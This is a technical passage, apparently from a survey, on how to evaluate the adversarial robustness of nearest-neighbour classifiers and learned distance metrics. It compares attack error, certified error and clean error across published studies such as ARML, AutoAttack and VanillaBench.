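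Σᵢ max{wᵢ(‖x̃ᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖².

Here wᵢ is 1 for a guide sample x̃ᵢ with a wrong label and −1 for one with the right label. The sum falls to zero once the wrong-label guides are closer than η and the right-label guides are farther than η, both by a tiny margin Δ that prevents ties. The last term keeps the perturbation short, and the attacker finds the constant c by binary search. In the experiments, the attack updates η and the guides every 20 steps. It runs once from the original image and once from each of three nearby wrong-label examples, and keeps the shortest perturbation that fools the real classifier.

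The paper covers only the Euclidean distance for plain K-NN, but the same formula would work for a Mahalanobis metric. The attacker would replace the squared distance inside the sum with d(x + δ, x̃ᵢ), whose gradient with respect to δ is 2M(x + δ − x̃ᵢ), and would measure η in the same metric. The final term would not change, because the limit on the attacker applies in the input space.

The imitation can also be a neural network. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) train a small one to predict how the K neighbours will vote, using K = 75 on features from an image classifier. On MNIST, a one-step gradient attack left K-NN with an accuracy of 44.5% without this network and 15.3% with it. For an attack that takes many small steps, the accuracies were 2.1% and 1.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the many-step attack left 5.8% accuracy without the network and 7.5% with it, so an evaluator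 who ran only the attack with the network would have reported a lower attack error than the one without it gives.

### Solving for nearby regions

Attacks based on quadratic programmes keep the true boundaries of the K-NN classifier and save time by considering only a few regions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues take the wrong-label training points closest to the query, find the region containing each one, and solve for the point in that region closest to the query. The approximation assumes that the best region is among those few. This is often true for K = 1, but as K grows, a fixed number of regions covers a rapidly shrinking share of all the regions.

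The 2019 attack by Wang and colleagues chooses points greedily. For K = 11, it picks six nearby points that share one wrong label and solves for the shortest change that makes all six closer than every right-label point. It then drops the five right-label points that the vote can tolerate, choosing ones whose boundaries constrained that change, and solves again. The result is a valid adversarial example, but a different choice of either group of points might have produced a shorter change.

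*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) describes a search that expands outward from the query, visiting neighbouring regions in order of distance until it reaches one with a different label. In the six-point example with K = 1, the expanding circle first touches the region of (0, −2), at a distance of 0.75. That point has the right label, so the search continues until it touches the region of (0, 3) at 1.333, which is the exact answer. The search cannot miss a closer region if it runs to completion, but the number of regions it must visit grows quickly with K and with the number of features. The method therefore uses approximations for larger K. The paper reports that, in tests on seven datasets with K = 3, 5 and 7, it found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks did.

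### Calibrating attacks on one nearest neighbour

For K = 1, the exact value of ε* is available, so an evaluator can measure how much an attack overshoots it. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 for the earlier attacks and for shortened versions of their own method. They tuned every attack until it succeeded on all 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack on 1-NN | MNIST, mean size | Above exact | Time for 100 images | Fashion-MNIST, mean size | Above exact |
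|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.491 | – | 178 s | 1.128 | – |
| Ten quadratic programmes | 1.491 | 0% | 108 s | 1.128 | 0% |
| One quadratic programme | 1.530 | 3% | 44 s | 1.142 | 1% |
| Smooth substitute (the 2016 method) | 1.616 | 8% | 164 s | 1.264 | 12% |
| Line to an example, best of ten | 1.755 | 18% | 512 s | 1.413 | 25% |
| Line to one example | 1.851 | 24% | 145 s | 1.446 | 28% |
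| Line to a class mean | 4.561 | 206% | 41 s | 4.179 | 270% |

All these attacks had a success rate of 100%, but their perturbations differ in length by a factor of three. A success rate without a radius is therefore almost useless for judging the quality of an attack, and so is running time. The best-of-ten line attack took nearly three times as long as the exact method and still overshot by 18%.

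The comparison is fair only if the exact answer and the attack follow the same constraints. Sitawarin and Wagner require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, as in a real image, but the quadratic programmes of Wang and colleagues do not include this constraint. An exact answer computed without it may be smaller than any valid image allows, and part of an attack's apparent overshoot would then come from the mismatch.

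A good result at K = 1 is also no guarantee for larger K. Sitawarin and Wagner compared three attacks in 2020 on 200 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, with a gallery of 2,000. The mean perturbation sizes were:

| K | Nearby regions (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues) | Sigmoid substitute (2019) | Revised substitute (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 | 3.434 | 2.748 |
| 3 | 2.986 | 3.913 | 2.967 |
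| 5 | 3.247 | 3.976 | 3.091 |

At K = 1, searching 50 nearby regions finds the exact shortest perturbation, while the revised substitute finds perturbations that are 11% too long. At K = 5, the substitute finds perturbations 5% shorter than those from the region search. The substitute takes about five minutes per 100 images, while the region search takes 2 hours at K = 1, 11 hours at K = 3 and 44 hours at K = 5.

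An evaluator using only the region search would conclude that going from one neighbour to five raises the average perturbation by 0.772. The better attack shows that the true increase is at most 0.616, so at least a fifth of the apparent gain came from the search performing worse with five neighbours. It is unknown how much of the rest is real.

The same problem may affect the 2019 results on zeros and eights, where Wang and colleagues' attack needed larger changes as K grew from 1 to 9. The line to the class mean doesn't depend on K, and the distance needed along it to change the prediction fell slightly, from 5.282 to 5.176. In that direction, then, a vote among nine neighbours was no harder to overturn than a single neighbour's. This is weak evidence because the direction is far from the best one, but it is consistent with the attack's search explaining some of the rise.

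### How stronger attacks changed published results

In practice, the percentage by which an attack overshoots varies a lot between classifiers. If it were the same for all of them, the attack's results could still be used to rank them correctly. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 paper also tests seven MNIST classifiers that use K-NN, six of them on features from a neural network. "Adversarially trained" means the network was trained on attacked images as well as clean ones.

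| Classifier | 2019 attack, mean size | 2020 attack, mean size | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-NN on pixels, K = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 | 34% |
| K-NN on one layer | 2.10 | 1.52 | 28% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 2.93 | 2.30 | 22% |
| Deep K-NN (neighbours from four layers) | 1.99 | 1.75 | 12% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 2.68 | 2.46 | 8% |
| Dubey and colleagues' compressed features | 2.01 | 1.26 | 37% |
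| The same, adversarially trained | 2.70 | 2.40 | 11% |

K-NN on pixels looks the most robust of the seven classifiers under the older attack but comes fourth under the newer one, while adversarially trained Deep K-NN moves from fourth to first. A standard gradient attack needed an average change of 2.83 to fool an adversarially trained network without K-NN. Two of the seven classifiers appeared more robust than this network in the older results, but none does in the newer ones. The method of Dubey and colleagues, without adversarial training, drops below an undefended network, which took an average change of 1.40 to fool.

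The same problem has appeared on a larger scale in research on neural networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each model. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran the suite on more than 50 published models, and for all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Three of the four attacks use gradients, so applying the suite to plain K-NN requires a smooth substitute.

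AutoAttack can itself make a defence look far more robust than it is. A defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" feeds an image classifier noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers with a rule, CrossMax, that limits the influence of any one layer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the official code and tested it on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255. Accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack.

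They then built an attack for this particular defence. Ordinary gradient descent with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over several random runs to cancel out the noise reduced it to 27.5%. With more steps, more averaging and a different loss function, accuracy ended at 11.3%.

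Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image lowered accuracy to 10.9%. For the same model at the same radius, attack error was 38.2% under the standard suite and 89.1% under the adapted attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6% under the adapted attacks.

None of the techniques was new. The defence had also looked trustworthy because large perturbations computed from its gradients resembled the target class, as they do for many robust models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images are not reliable evidence of robustness.

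### Checks on an attack result

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and the K-NN results show what each can catch.

Attack error should reach 100% when the radius is large enough. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the query with an image of something else, so any remaining accuracy means the search missed changes that would have worked. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 tests on MNIST, the line attack toward a nearby cluster could make changes of any size but reduced K-NN accuracy only from 95.7% to 78.3%. A weak attack can still pass this check, as the class-mean attack in the calibration table shows.

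More iterations or restarts should change attack error very little. If it is still rising when the computation stops, the reported value is too low. A stable value may also be too low, because repeating a search doesn't help much if the method searches in the wrong place. On Fashion-MNIST, using the best of ten lines instead of a single line shortened the average perturbation by only 2%, although the exact answer was another 20% lower.

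A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one, since it uses less information. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. On MNIST under the ℓ2 norm, the gradient-based sigmoid attack from 2019 left 9.9% accuracy, while moving images toward a class mean left 5.9%. The sigmoid attack found shorter perturbations on average (6.6 compared with 8.6), but it failed on some images that the much simpler method broke. For K-NN, the evaluator should run a label-only search alongside the attack on the smooth substitute and count an input as broken if either succeeds.

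The attack also has to suit the classifier under test. For a learned metric, it has to use the classifier's own matrix M, gallery and K at every step, including when it selects nearby examples to aim for. An attack that picks its targets by Euclidean distance may work well against the Euclidean baseline but poorly against a metric that stretches the space. The learned metric would then appear more robust even if the two were equally robust.

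Evaluators can test an attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues used a published test that retrains the last layer of a network so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. A similar test is easier for K-NN, because the evaluator can set K = 1, keep the same metric and gallery, and compare the attack's result with the exact answer for each input.

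Finally, evaluators should check that successful perturbations stay within the radius. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated the attack's success because of a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, who created the defence, found the mistake. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate script to check them against the original images and the original defence.

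## What clean error adds and which baseline it needs

A distance metric can produce a classifier that is perfectly stable but useless because it gives every input the same label. If M is the zero matrix, every stored example is at distance zero from every query, so a K-NN classifier that breaks ties in a fixed order always returns the same label.

Attack error and certified error offer some protection against this because they include clean error, but not at large radii. With two classes, always returning the more common label gives an error of at most 0.5 at every radius. On Splice, the two-class DNA dataset, Wang and colleagues report 1-NN robust errors from 0.526 to 0.809 at radius 0.3, so all six metrics do worse than the constant answer. Only clean error reveals the problem with the constant answer, which may misclassify half of the unaltered inputs, while 1-NN with the best of the six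 metrics misclassifies 13%.

More stability can even mean less accuracy under random noise. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that this happens when a classifier is right less than half the time. With two labels, noise that flips a wrong label makes it right. Suppose a classifier is right on 40% of inputs, and noise flips 20% of its predictions, right and wrong alike. Its accuracy under noise is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%, compared with 40% if the noise flipped nothing. Attack error cannot fall below clean error in this way.

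### Total error and added error

Attack error at any radius is clean error plus added error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the attack changes its prediction. Certified error is clean error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but whose predictions are not proven to hold out to that radius. Clean error cancels when attack error is subtracted from certified error, so a gap of 0.2 means that 20% of inputs are classified correctly but neither broken by the attack nor certified, whether the metric's clean error is low or high.

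Because the 1-NN results are exact, the table for Splice needs only one total error at each radius. It compares the Euclidean distance, ARML and neighbourhood components analysis (NCA). NCA is an ordinary metric-learning algorithm that maximises a smoothed version of nearest-neighbour accuracy on the training set.

| Splice, 1-NN | Euclidean | NCA | ARML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.320 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
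| Total error at radius 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.252 | 0.233 |
| Added error | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| Added error as a share of inputs first correct | 28.4% | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Total error at radius 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.758 |
| Added error | 0.560 | 0.706 | 0.628 |
| Added error as a share of inputs first correct | 82.4% | 81.1% | 72.2% |

Total error is how often the classifier will be wrong if someone attacks every input. Someone who already uses the metric can use added error to see how many extra mistakes an attacker could cause. The share of initially correct inputs that become wrong under attack gives the chance that a correct prediction will fail.

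At radius 0.1, the metrics rank in the same order on all three measures. At radius 0.5, the Euclidean distance has the highest total error but the smallest added error, because it starts with only 68 correct answers per hundred, compared with 87 for the other two, so fewer can become errors. It ranks last again when the added error is divided by the number of correct answers.

That share also has a weakness, because it covers different inputs for each metric. If NCA correctly classifies many borderline inputs that the Euclidean distance gets wrong, an attacker will break those easily, and NCA's share will look worse because it got them right. Comparing the metrics only on inputs that both classify correctly would avoid this, but it requires results for each input, and the published tables contain only totals.

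The choice of measure can reverse a general conclusion as well as a ranking. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and sound, on imperfect data. Models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more accurate on the imperfect data, but their accuracy tends to fall faster after adjusting for clean accuracy.

Small differences in the Splice table may be noise. Wang and colleagues computed the robust errors on 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs. The Euclidean clean error is 0.320 on that sample and 0.295 on the full test set of 2,175, a difference of 0.025. At radius 0.1, the added errors of NCA and ARML differ by less than that, 0.019.

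### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

ARML matches NCA's clean error on Splice and has a lower robust error at every radius tested. Much of the research on neural networks suggests that a more robust model would have a higher clean error. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem in which this tradeoff is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak ones. A weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless by itself.

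With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average of those features is on the correct side of zero for more than 99% of inputs. But an attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong more than 99% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

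More data doesn't help, because after the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look like them, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variation in which the best possible clean accuracy is 94.4%, while a robust classifier has 88.0% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

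On real images, Tsipras and colleagues find that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when there are few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reduces it when there are many.

The construction depends on classes that overlap, since the noise gives the weak features of both classes the same range of values. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes overlap too. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the closest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances they found:

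| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance to another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size. The same holds between training images, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images.

If classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors at any radius below r. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the closest possible member. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

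The catch is in "possible member". An actual 1-NN classifier has only the stored examples, and the closest one with the right label may be far away. That is how 1-NN could still fail on about 27% of MNIST images at this attack size in the 2019 experiments. (It also chose neighbours by Euclidean distance, not ℓ∞.)

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. The methods that gave the most robust networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the gap for two of these methods and improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) disputes the inference that an algorithm can learn a robust classifier because one exists. It describes a family of problems in which a fully robust classifier exists and an algorithm can learn a fully accurate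 one, but argues that an algorithm still may not be able to learn one that is both.

So a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data, but probably not for the standard image datasets. Evaluators can't predict from either result how much accuracy a particular training method will lose, so they have to measure the loss against a baseline.

### The undefended baseline

If a paper reports only that a robust model has 84% clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether making the model robust lowered that accuracy by two percentage points or ten. Bunzel (2026) criticizes research on adversarial training for this omission, and *VanillaBench* tries to supply the missing figure. It takes 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, and subtracts an undefended ("vanilla") model's accuracy from the clean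 accuracy of each. Bunzel uses several baselines, including the best undefended model on record, the median one, the best one available in the year the robust model was published, and one with the same architecture.

| Dataset and attack size | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to best undefended model | Mean gap to same architecture (models matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.92 (41) |
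| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 (30) |

The last column includes only exact matches. For 94 other models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the undefended architecture and substituted a related one. With these substitutes, the CIFAR-100 gap grows to −17.47, but that figure looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a reported gap of −20.21, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. The paper gives that accuracy for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset.

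Even an exact match controls only for architecture. The robust and undefended models may have had different training data or training recipes, and for ImageNet Bunzel deliberately uses accuracies from an older recipe, although an improved one exists. The gaps are therefore rough estimates of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A few models exceed their matched baselines, by up to 0.40 points, although the paper's conclusion calls the gaps "universally negative".

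On ImageNet, the mean increase in clean error is 17.88 points over the best undefended model and 9.48 over the median one, so an author who is free to choose the baseline can nearly halve the reported increase. The case for naming the baseline doesn't depend on the exact size of these gaps.

VanillaBench covers classifiers, not distance metrics, so its gaps may not carry over to metrics. Robust metrics built on CLIP, a network that embeds images and text, even gain clean accuracy on one task. But the choice of baseline matters just as much for a metric as for a classifier. On Fashion-MNIST with 1-NN, ARML has a clean error of 0.127, better than the Euclidean distance (0.145) but worse than NCA (0.116). Whether choosing ARML for its robustness means losing clean accuracy depends on which of these two baselines the evaluator would otherwise have used.

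### Equal tuning

A baseline is only useful if the comparison is fair. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found many unfair comparisons in deep metric learning, where a neural network computes the embedding. For example, a widely cited paper from 2017 used a network called ResNet50 while its competitors used GoogleNet. Without any metric learning, ResNet50 already found a correct nearest neighbour for 48.7% of images in CUB200, a set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Most papers also had no validation set, so researchers chose settings, and often when to stop training, by test accuracy.

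Musgrave and colleagues then compared 14 methods, 13 of them plain loss functions (the objectives that training minimises). They used the same network, embedding size and image processing for every method. They tuned each one with 50 rounds of automated search, using cross-validation on the training classes, and averaged ten runs with the best settings. Many papers had claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006 that pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart. With equal tuning, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest neighbour for 59.7% of the CUB200 images, compared with 60.2% for ArcFace, a loss from 2019. Differences were larger on Cars196, a set of car photographs, but the overall trend from 2006 to 2019 was nearly flat.

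*Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reruns a few newer losses in the same way and leaves a full recheck to future work. In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) found from tens of thousands of training runs that the best loss depends on the batch size, the number of images the network processes at each step. Losses like ArcFace, which train an extra classification layer, do better with small batches, and contrastive losses overtake them at around 256 to 512 images. The extra layer needs a learning rate of about 1, while the rest of the network needs about 0.000001. Using the small value for both often reduces accuracy by more than 10%.

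*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the flat trend. It compared seven losses with mostly fixed settings, including a single learning rate of 0.0001. On Cars196, the share of correct nearest neighbours ranged from 11% to 43%. ArcFace, which was among the best methods in 2020, reached only 13%, and Zeng, Niu and colleagues suspect a mismatch of scale. The N-pair loss reached 11% and InfoNCE 24%, although Musgrave and colleagues treat these as two names for the same loss. Differences this large probably reflect settings and implementation as much as the losses themselves.

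Wang and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis metrics more evenly than many of these papers do, but not fully equally. They kept ARML's settings the same on all six datasets and ran NCA, LMNN and the other learned baselines with a software library's defaults. Tuning each method on validation data might lower some baselines' clean errors, and therefore their total errors at every radius.

### Clean performance outside classification

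Many metrics never assign a label, so they need a different clean measure. In image search, the usual measure is recall at 1, the share of queries whose nearest gallery item belongs to the right class. If 1-NN uses the same gallery, recall at 1 equals one minus its clean error.

Recall at 1 depends only on the first result. Suppose ten gallery images match a query. A search that returns one of them first and then nine wrong images gets the same 100% as a search that returns all ten. Musgrave and colleagues prefer MAP@R, which is calculated over as many results as there are matching images. It is the sum of the precision at each correct result, divided by the number of matching images, which gives 10% for the first search and 100% for the second.

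For metrics meant to imitate human perception, the clean measure is agreement with human similarity judgements. People choose which of two images looks closer to a reference image, and the evaluator counts how often the metric gives the chosen image the smaller distance.

A face verification system accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between them is below a threshold. Accepting photographs of two different people is a false match, and rejecting two photographs of the same person is a false non-match. Lowering the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so evaluators need both rates at the same threshold. A metric that puts every pair at distance zero would have no false non-matches, with or without an attack, but it would accept every pair of different people.

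## What the three errors show in a comparison of Mahalanobis metrics

In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang and colleagues compare ARML with the Euclidean distance and four ordinary learned metrics. They conclude that ordinary metric learning often makes a nearest-neighbour classifier easier to attack, and that ARML makes it harder to attack without raising its clean error. Their tables give errors at six radii, including zero, for every metric on six datasets. Some of the differences between metrics are proven for the inputs tested, but others could come from a weak attack, a loose bound or the choice of test inputs.

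### Six metrics on six datasets

Besides NCA and LMNN, the learned baselines are information-theoretic metric learning (ITML) and local Fisher discriminant analysis (LFDA). ITML searches for a matrix that satisfies constraints on similar and dissimilar pairs while staying close to a starting matrix. LFDA is a variant of a classical statistical method for finding directions in which the classes separate.

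Three of the datasets (MNIST, USPS and Pendigits) contain handwritten digits. The others are Fashion-MNIST, Splice and Satimage, a set of satellite measurements in six classes. The gallery is the full training set, which ranges from 1,000 examples for Splice to 60,000 each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For K = 1, Wang and colleagues compute the exact robust error on 1,000 random test inputs per dataset. For K = 11, they use the plane-distance bound for certified error and the Boundary Attack for attack error.

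The table below shows one radius for each of three datasets. The columns for K = 11 give clean, attack and certified error, in that order.

| Metric | MNIST, r = 1.0: 1-NN | K = 11 | Splice, r = 0.3: 1-NN | K = 11 | USPS, r = 1.0: 1-NN | K = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.274 | 0.031 / 0.104 / 0.360 | 0.800 | 0.306 / 0.608 / 0.965 | 0.585 | 0.058 / 0.211 / 0.586 |
| NCA | 0.452 | 0.027 / 0.120 / 0.528 | 0.584 | 0.103 / 0.414 / 0.659 | 0.888 | 0.063 / 0.365 / 0.903 |
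| LMNN | 0.999 | 0.036 / 0.336 / 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.149 / 0.492 / 0.851 | 1.000 | 0.055 / 0.890 / 1.000 |
| ITML | 0.928 | 0.084 / 0.355 / 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.279 / 0.603 / 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.072 / 0.708 / 0.999 |
| LFDA | 1.000 | 0.215 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.242 / 0.553 / 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.118 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| ARML | 0.222 | 0.032 / 0.077 / 0.276 | 0.526 | 0.128 / 0.380 / 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.053 / 0.209 / 0.527 |

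On MNIST with K = 1, LMNN and the Euclidean distance have almost the same clean error, 0.032 and 0.033. At radius 1.0, their robust errors are 0.999 and 0.274. At radius 0.5, LMNN fails on 641 of the 1,000 inputs and the Euclidean distance on 112. NCA has a lower clean error than either, 0.025, but it fails on 452 inputs at radius 1.0. Someone choosing among these metrics by clean error alone would pick NCA without knowing that it is less robust than the Euclidean distance at that radius.

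ARML's 1-NN robust error is the lowest or tied for lowest in all 30 combinations of dataset and positive radius. Its clean error is also lowest or tied for lowest on four of the six datasets. Wang and colleagues describe ARML as "much more robust than all the other methods" at every radius. That is a fair description of the comparison with LMNN on MNIST, but much too strong for the comparison with the Euclidean distance on Pendigits, where ARML's advantage ranges from two to eight inputs in a thousand. On USPS, ARML and the Euclidean distance are tied at radii 2.0 and 2.5. The Euclidean distance comes closest to ARML at every positive radius on every dataset except Splice, where NCA does.

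### The interval test

With K = 11, the true robust error lies somewhere between attack error and certified error. Suppose an evaluator tests two metrics, A and B, on the same inputs at the same radius and finds that A's certified error is below B's attack error. Then

robust error of A ≤ certified error of A < attack error of B ≤ robust error of B.

A is therefore more robust than B on those inputs, however weak the attack or loose the bound.

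Wang and colleagues appear to have used the same inputs for clean and certified error, as this argument requires. The two errors match exactly at radius zero for all five learned metrics on Splice, which would be very unlikely if the inputs differed.

On MNIST at radius 1.0, ARML's interval is [0.077, 0.276] and LMNN's is [0.336, 1.000]. The intervals don't overlap, so ARML is more robust on the tested inputs. The Euclidean interval is [0.104, 0.360], which overlaps ARML's. ARML has both the lower attack error and the lower certified error, but its true robust error could still be higher, for example 0.25 compared with 0.15 for the Euclidean distance. The Euclidean robust error minus ARML's could be anything from −0.172 to 0.283.

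The counts below come from applying the test to every positive radius in the K = 11 tables. Each cell gives the number of radii, out of five, at which ARML's certified error is below the baseline's attack error.

| Baseline | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Splice | Pendigits | Satimage | USPS | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| NCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
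| LMNN | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| ITML | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 23 |
| LFDA | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

ARML passes in 62 of 150 comparisons, and no baseline ever passes against ARML. But ARML never passes against NCA, and it passes against the Euclidean distance only on Splice, where the Euclidean distance misclassifies 31% of unaltered inputs. The K = 11 results therefore prove much less about ARML's advantage than the rows of lowest errors in the tables suggest.

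Two metrics may differ in robustness even if the test fails to separate them. For K = 1, the interval shrinks to a single number, the exact error. On MNIST at radius 1.0, this error is 0.222 for ARML and 0.274 for the Euclidean distance. These values separate the two metrics on the tested sample, but only for a classifier that uses one neighbour.

The same test can compare values of K. On Satimage at radius 0.15, the Euclidean distance has a certified error of 0.579 with K = 11 and an exact robust error of 0.642 with K = 1. If both errors were measured on the same inputs, voting among 11 neighbours is provably more robust there than using a single neighbour, even though the bound is loose. On MNIST at radius 1.0, the exact 1-NN error of 0.274 falls inside the K = 11 interval, so the effect of K remains unknown.

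### Two explanations for the gap at K = 11

On MNIST at radius 1.0, the gap between attack and certified error is 0.199 for ARML, 0.256 for the Euclidean distance and 0.664 for LMNN. The published totals don't show how much of each gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose bound.

With K = 1, an attacker can change LMNN's label for 999 inputs in a thousand, while with K = 11 the Boundary Attack succeeds on 336. The ten extra neighbours may make LMNN far more robust, or the attack may miss most of the changes that would work. Both effects could also vary between metrics. A metric that stretches a few directions leaves the attacker only a few useful ones, and random steps in a 784-dimensional space may find them slowly. The attack would then overstate LMNN's robustness more than that of the Euclidean distance.

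An evaluator could measure part of each effect at K = 1 by comparing the results of the Boundary Attack and the bound with the exact answers for all six metrics. Wang and colleagues have the exact answers but don't report this comparison. They also don't give the attack's query budget or number of starting points, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was. Even accurate measurements of these effects at K = 1 might not carry over to K = 11.

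Adding a second attack, such as Wang and colleagues' 2019 attack based on quadratic programmes, would be more direct. On zeros and eights from MNIST with K = 9, the changes it found were on average 9% shorter than those found by moving in a straight line toward a cluster of wrong-label examples. Adapting it to a Mahalanobis distance would require little more than the new formula for the planes. Any rise in attack error would show how much of the gap came from the Boundary Attack, but if the error stayed the same, the cause of the gap would still be unknown.

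At large radii, certified error often reaches 1.000 and no longer distinguishes between metrics. On MNIST at radius 1.5, LMNN and ITML both have a certified error of 1.000, but LMNN has an attack error of 0.775 and ITML 0.510. The attack errors suggest that ITML is more robust at this radius, but the certified errors don't confirm it. At radius 1.0, LMNN has the lower attack error, 0.336 compared with 0.355 for ITML.

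### Rankings that change with the radius

NCA and ARML change places on Splice with K = 11:

| Radius | NCA: attack | NCA: certified | ARML: attack | ARML: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean error) | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.415 | 0.273 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.414 | 0.659 | 0.380 | 0.509 |
| 0.4 | 0.570 | 0.824 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
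| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.921 | 0.639 | 0.819 |

NCA has lower errors at radii 0 and 0.1, and ARML has lower errors from 0.3 upward. At 0.2, the attack errors differ by one input, while ARML's certified error counts 70 fewer inputs than NCA's. NCA's advantage at 0.1 comes from its lower clean error, since the attack adds about the same amount to both metrics' errors (0.070 for NCA and 0.068 for ARML). Someone who expects only very small changes to the input would reasonably choose NCA. With K = 1, though, the two metrics tie at radius 0 and ARML has the lower error at every positive radius, so the better choice depends on K as well as the radius.

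Attack error and certified error can also rank metrics differently at the same radius. On USPS at radius 2.5 with K = 11, ARML's certified error is 0.997 and the Euclidean distance's is 1.000, but their attack errors are 0.785 and 0.751. A paper that reported only certified errors would put ARML ahead by three inputs, while reporting only attack errors would put it behind by 34. ARML's interval from attack error to certified error lies inside the Euclidean one, so neither error settles which metric is more robust.

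Such crossings also occur among neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting robust error against the radius instead of reporting it at one point. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 with four robust methods. These are the attack errors at three common ℓ∞ radii:

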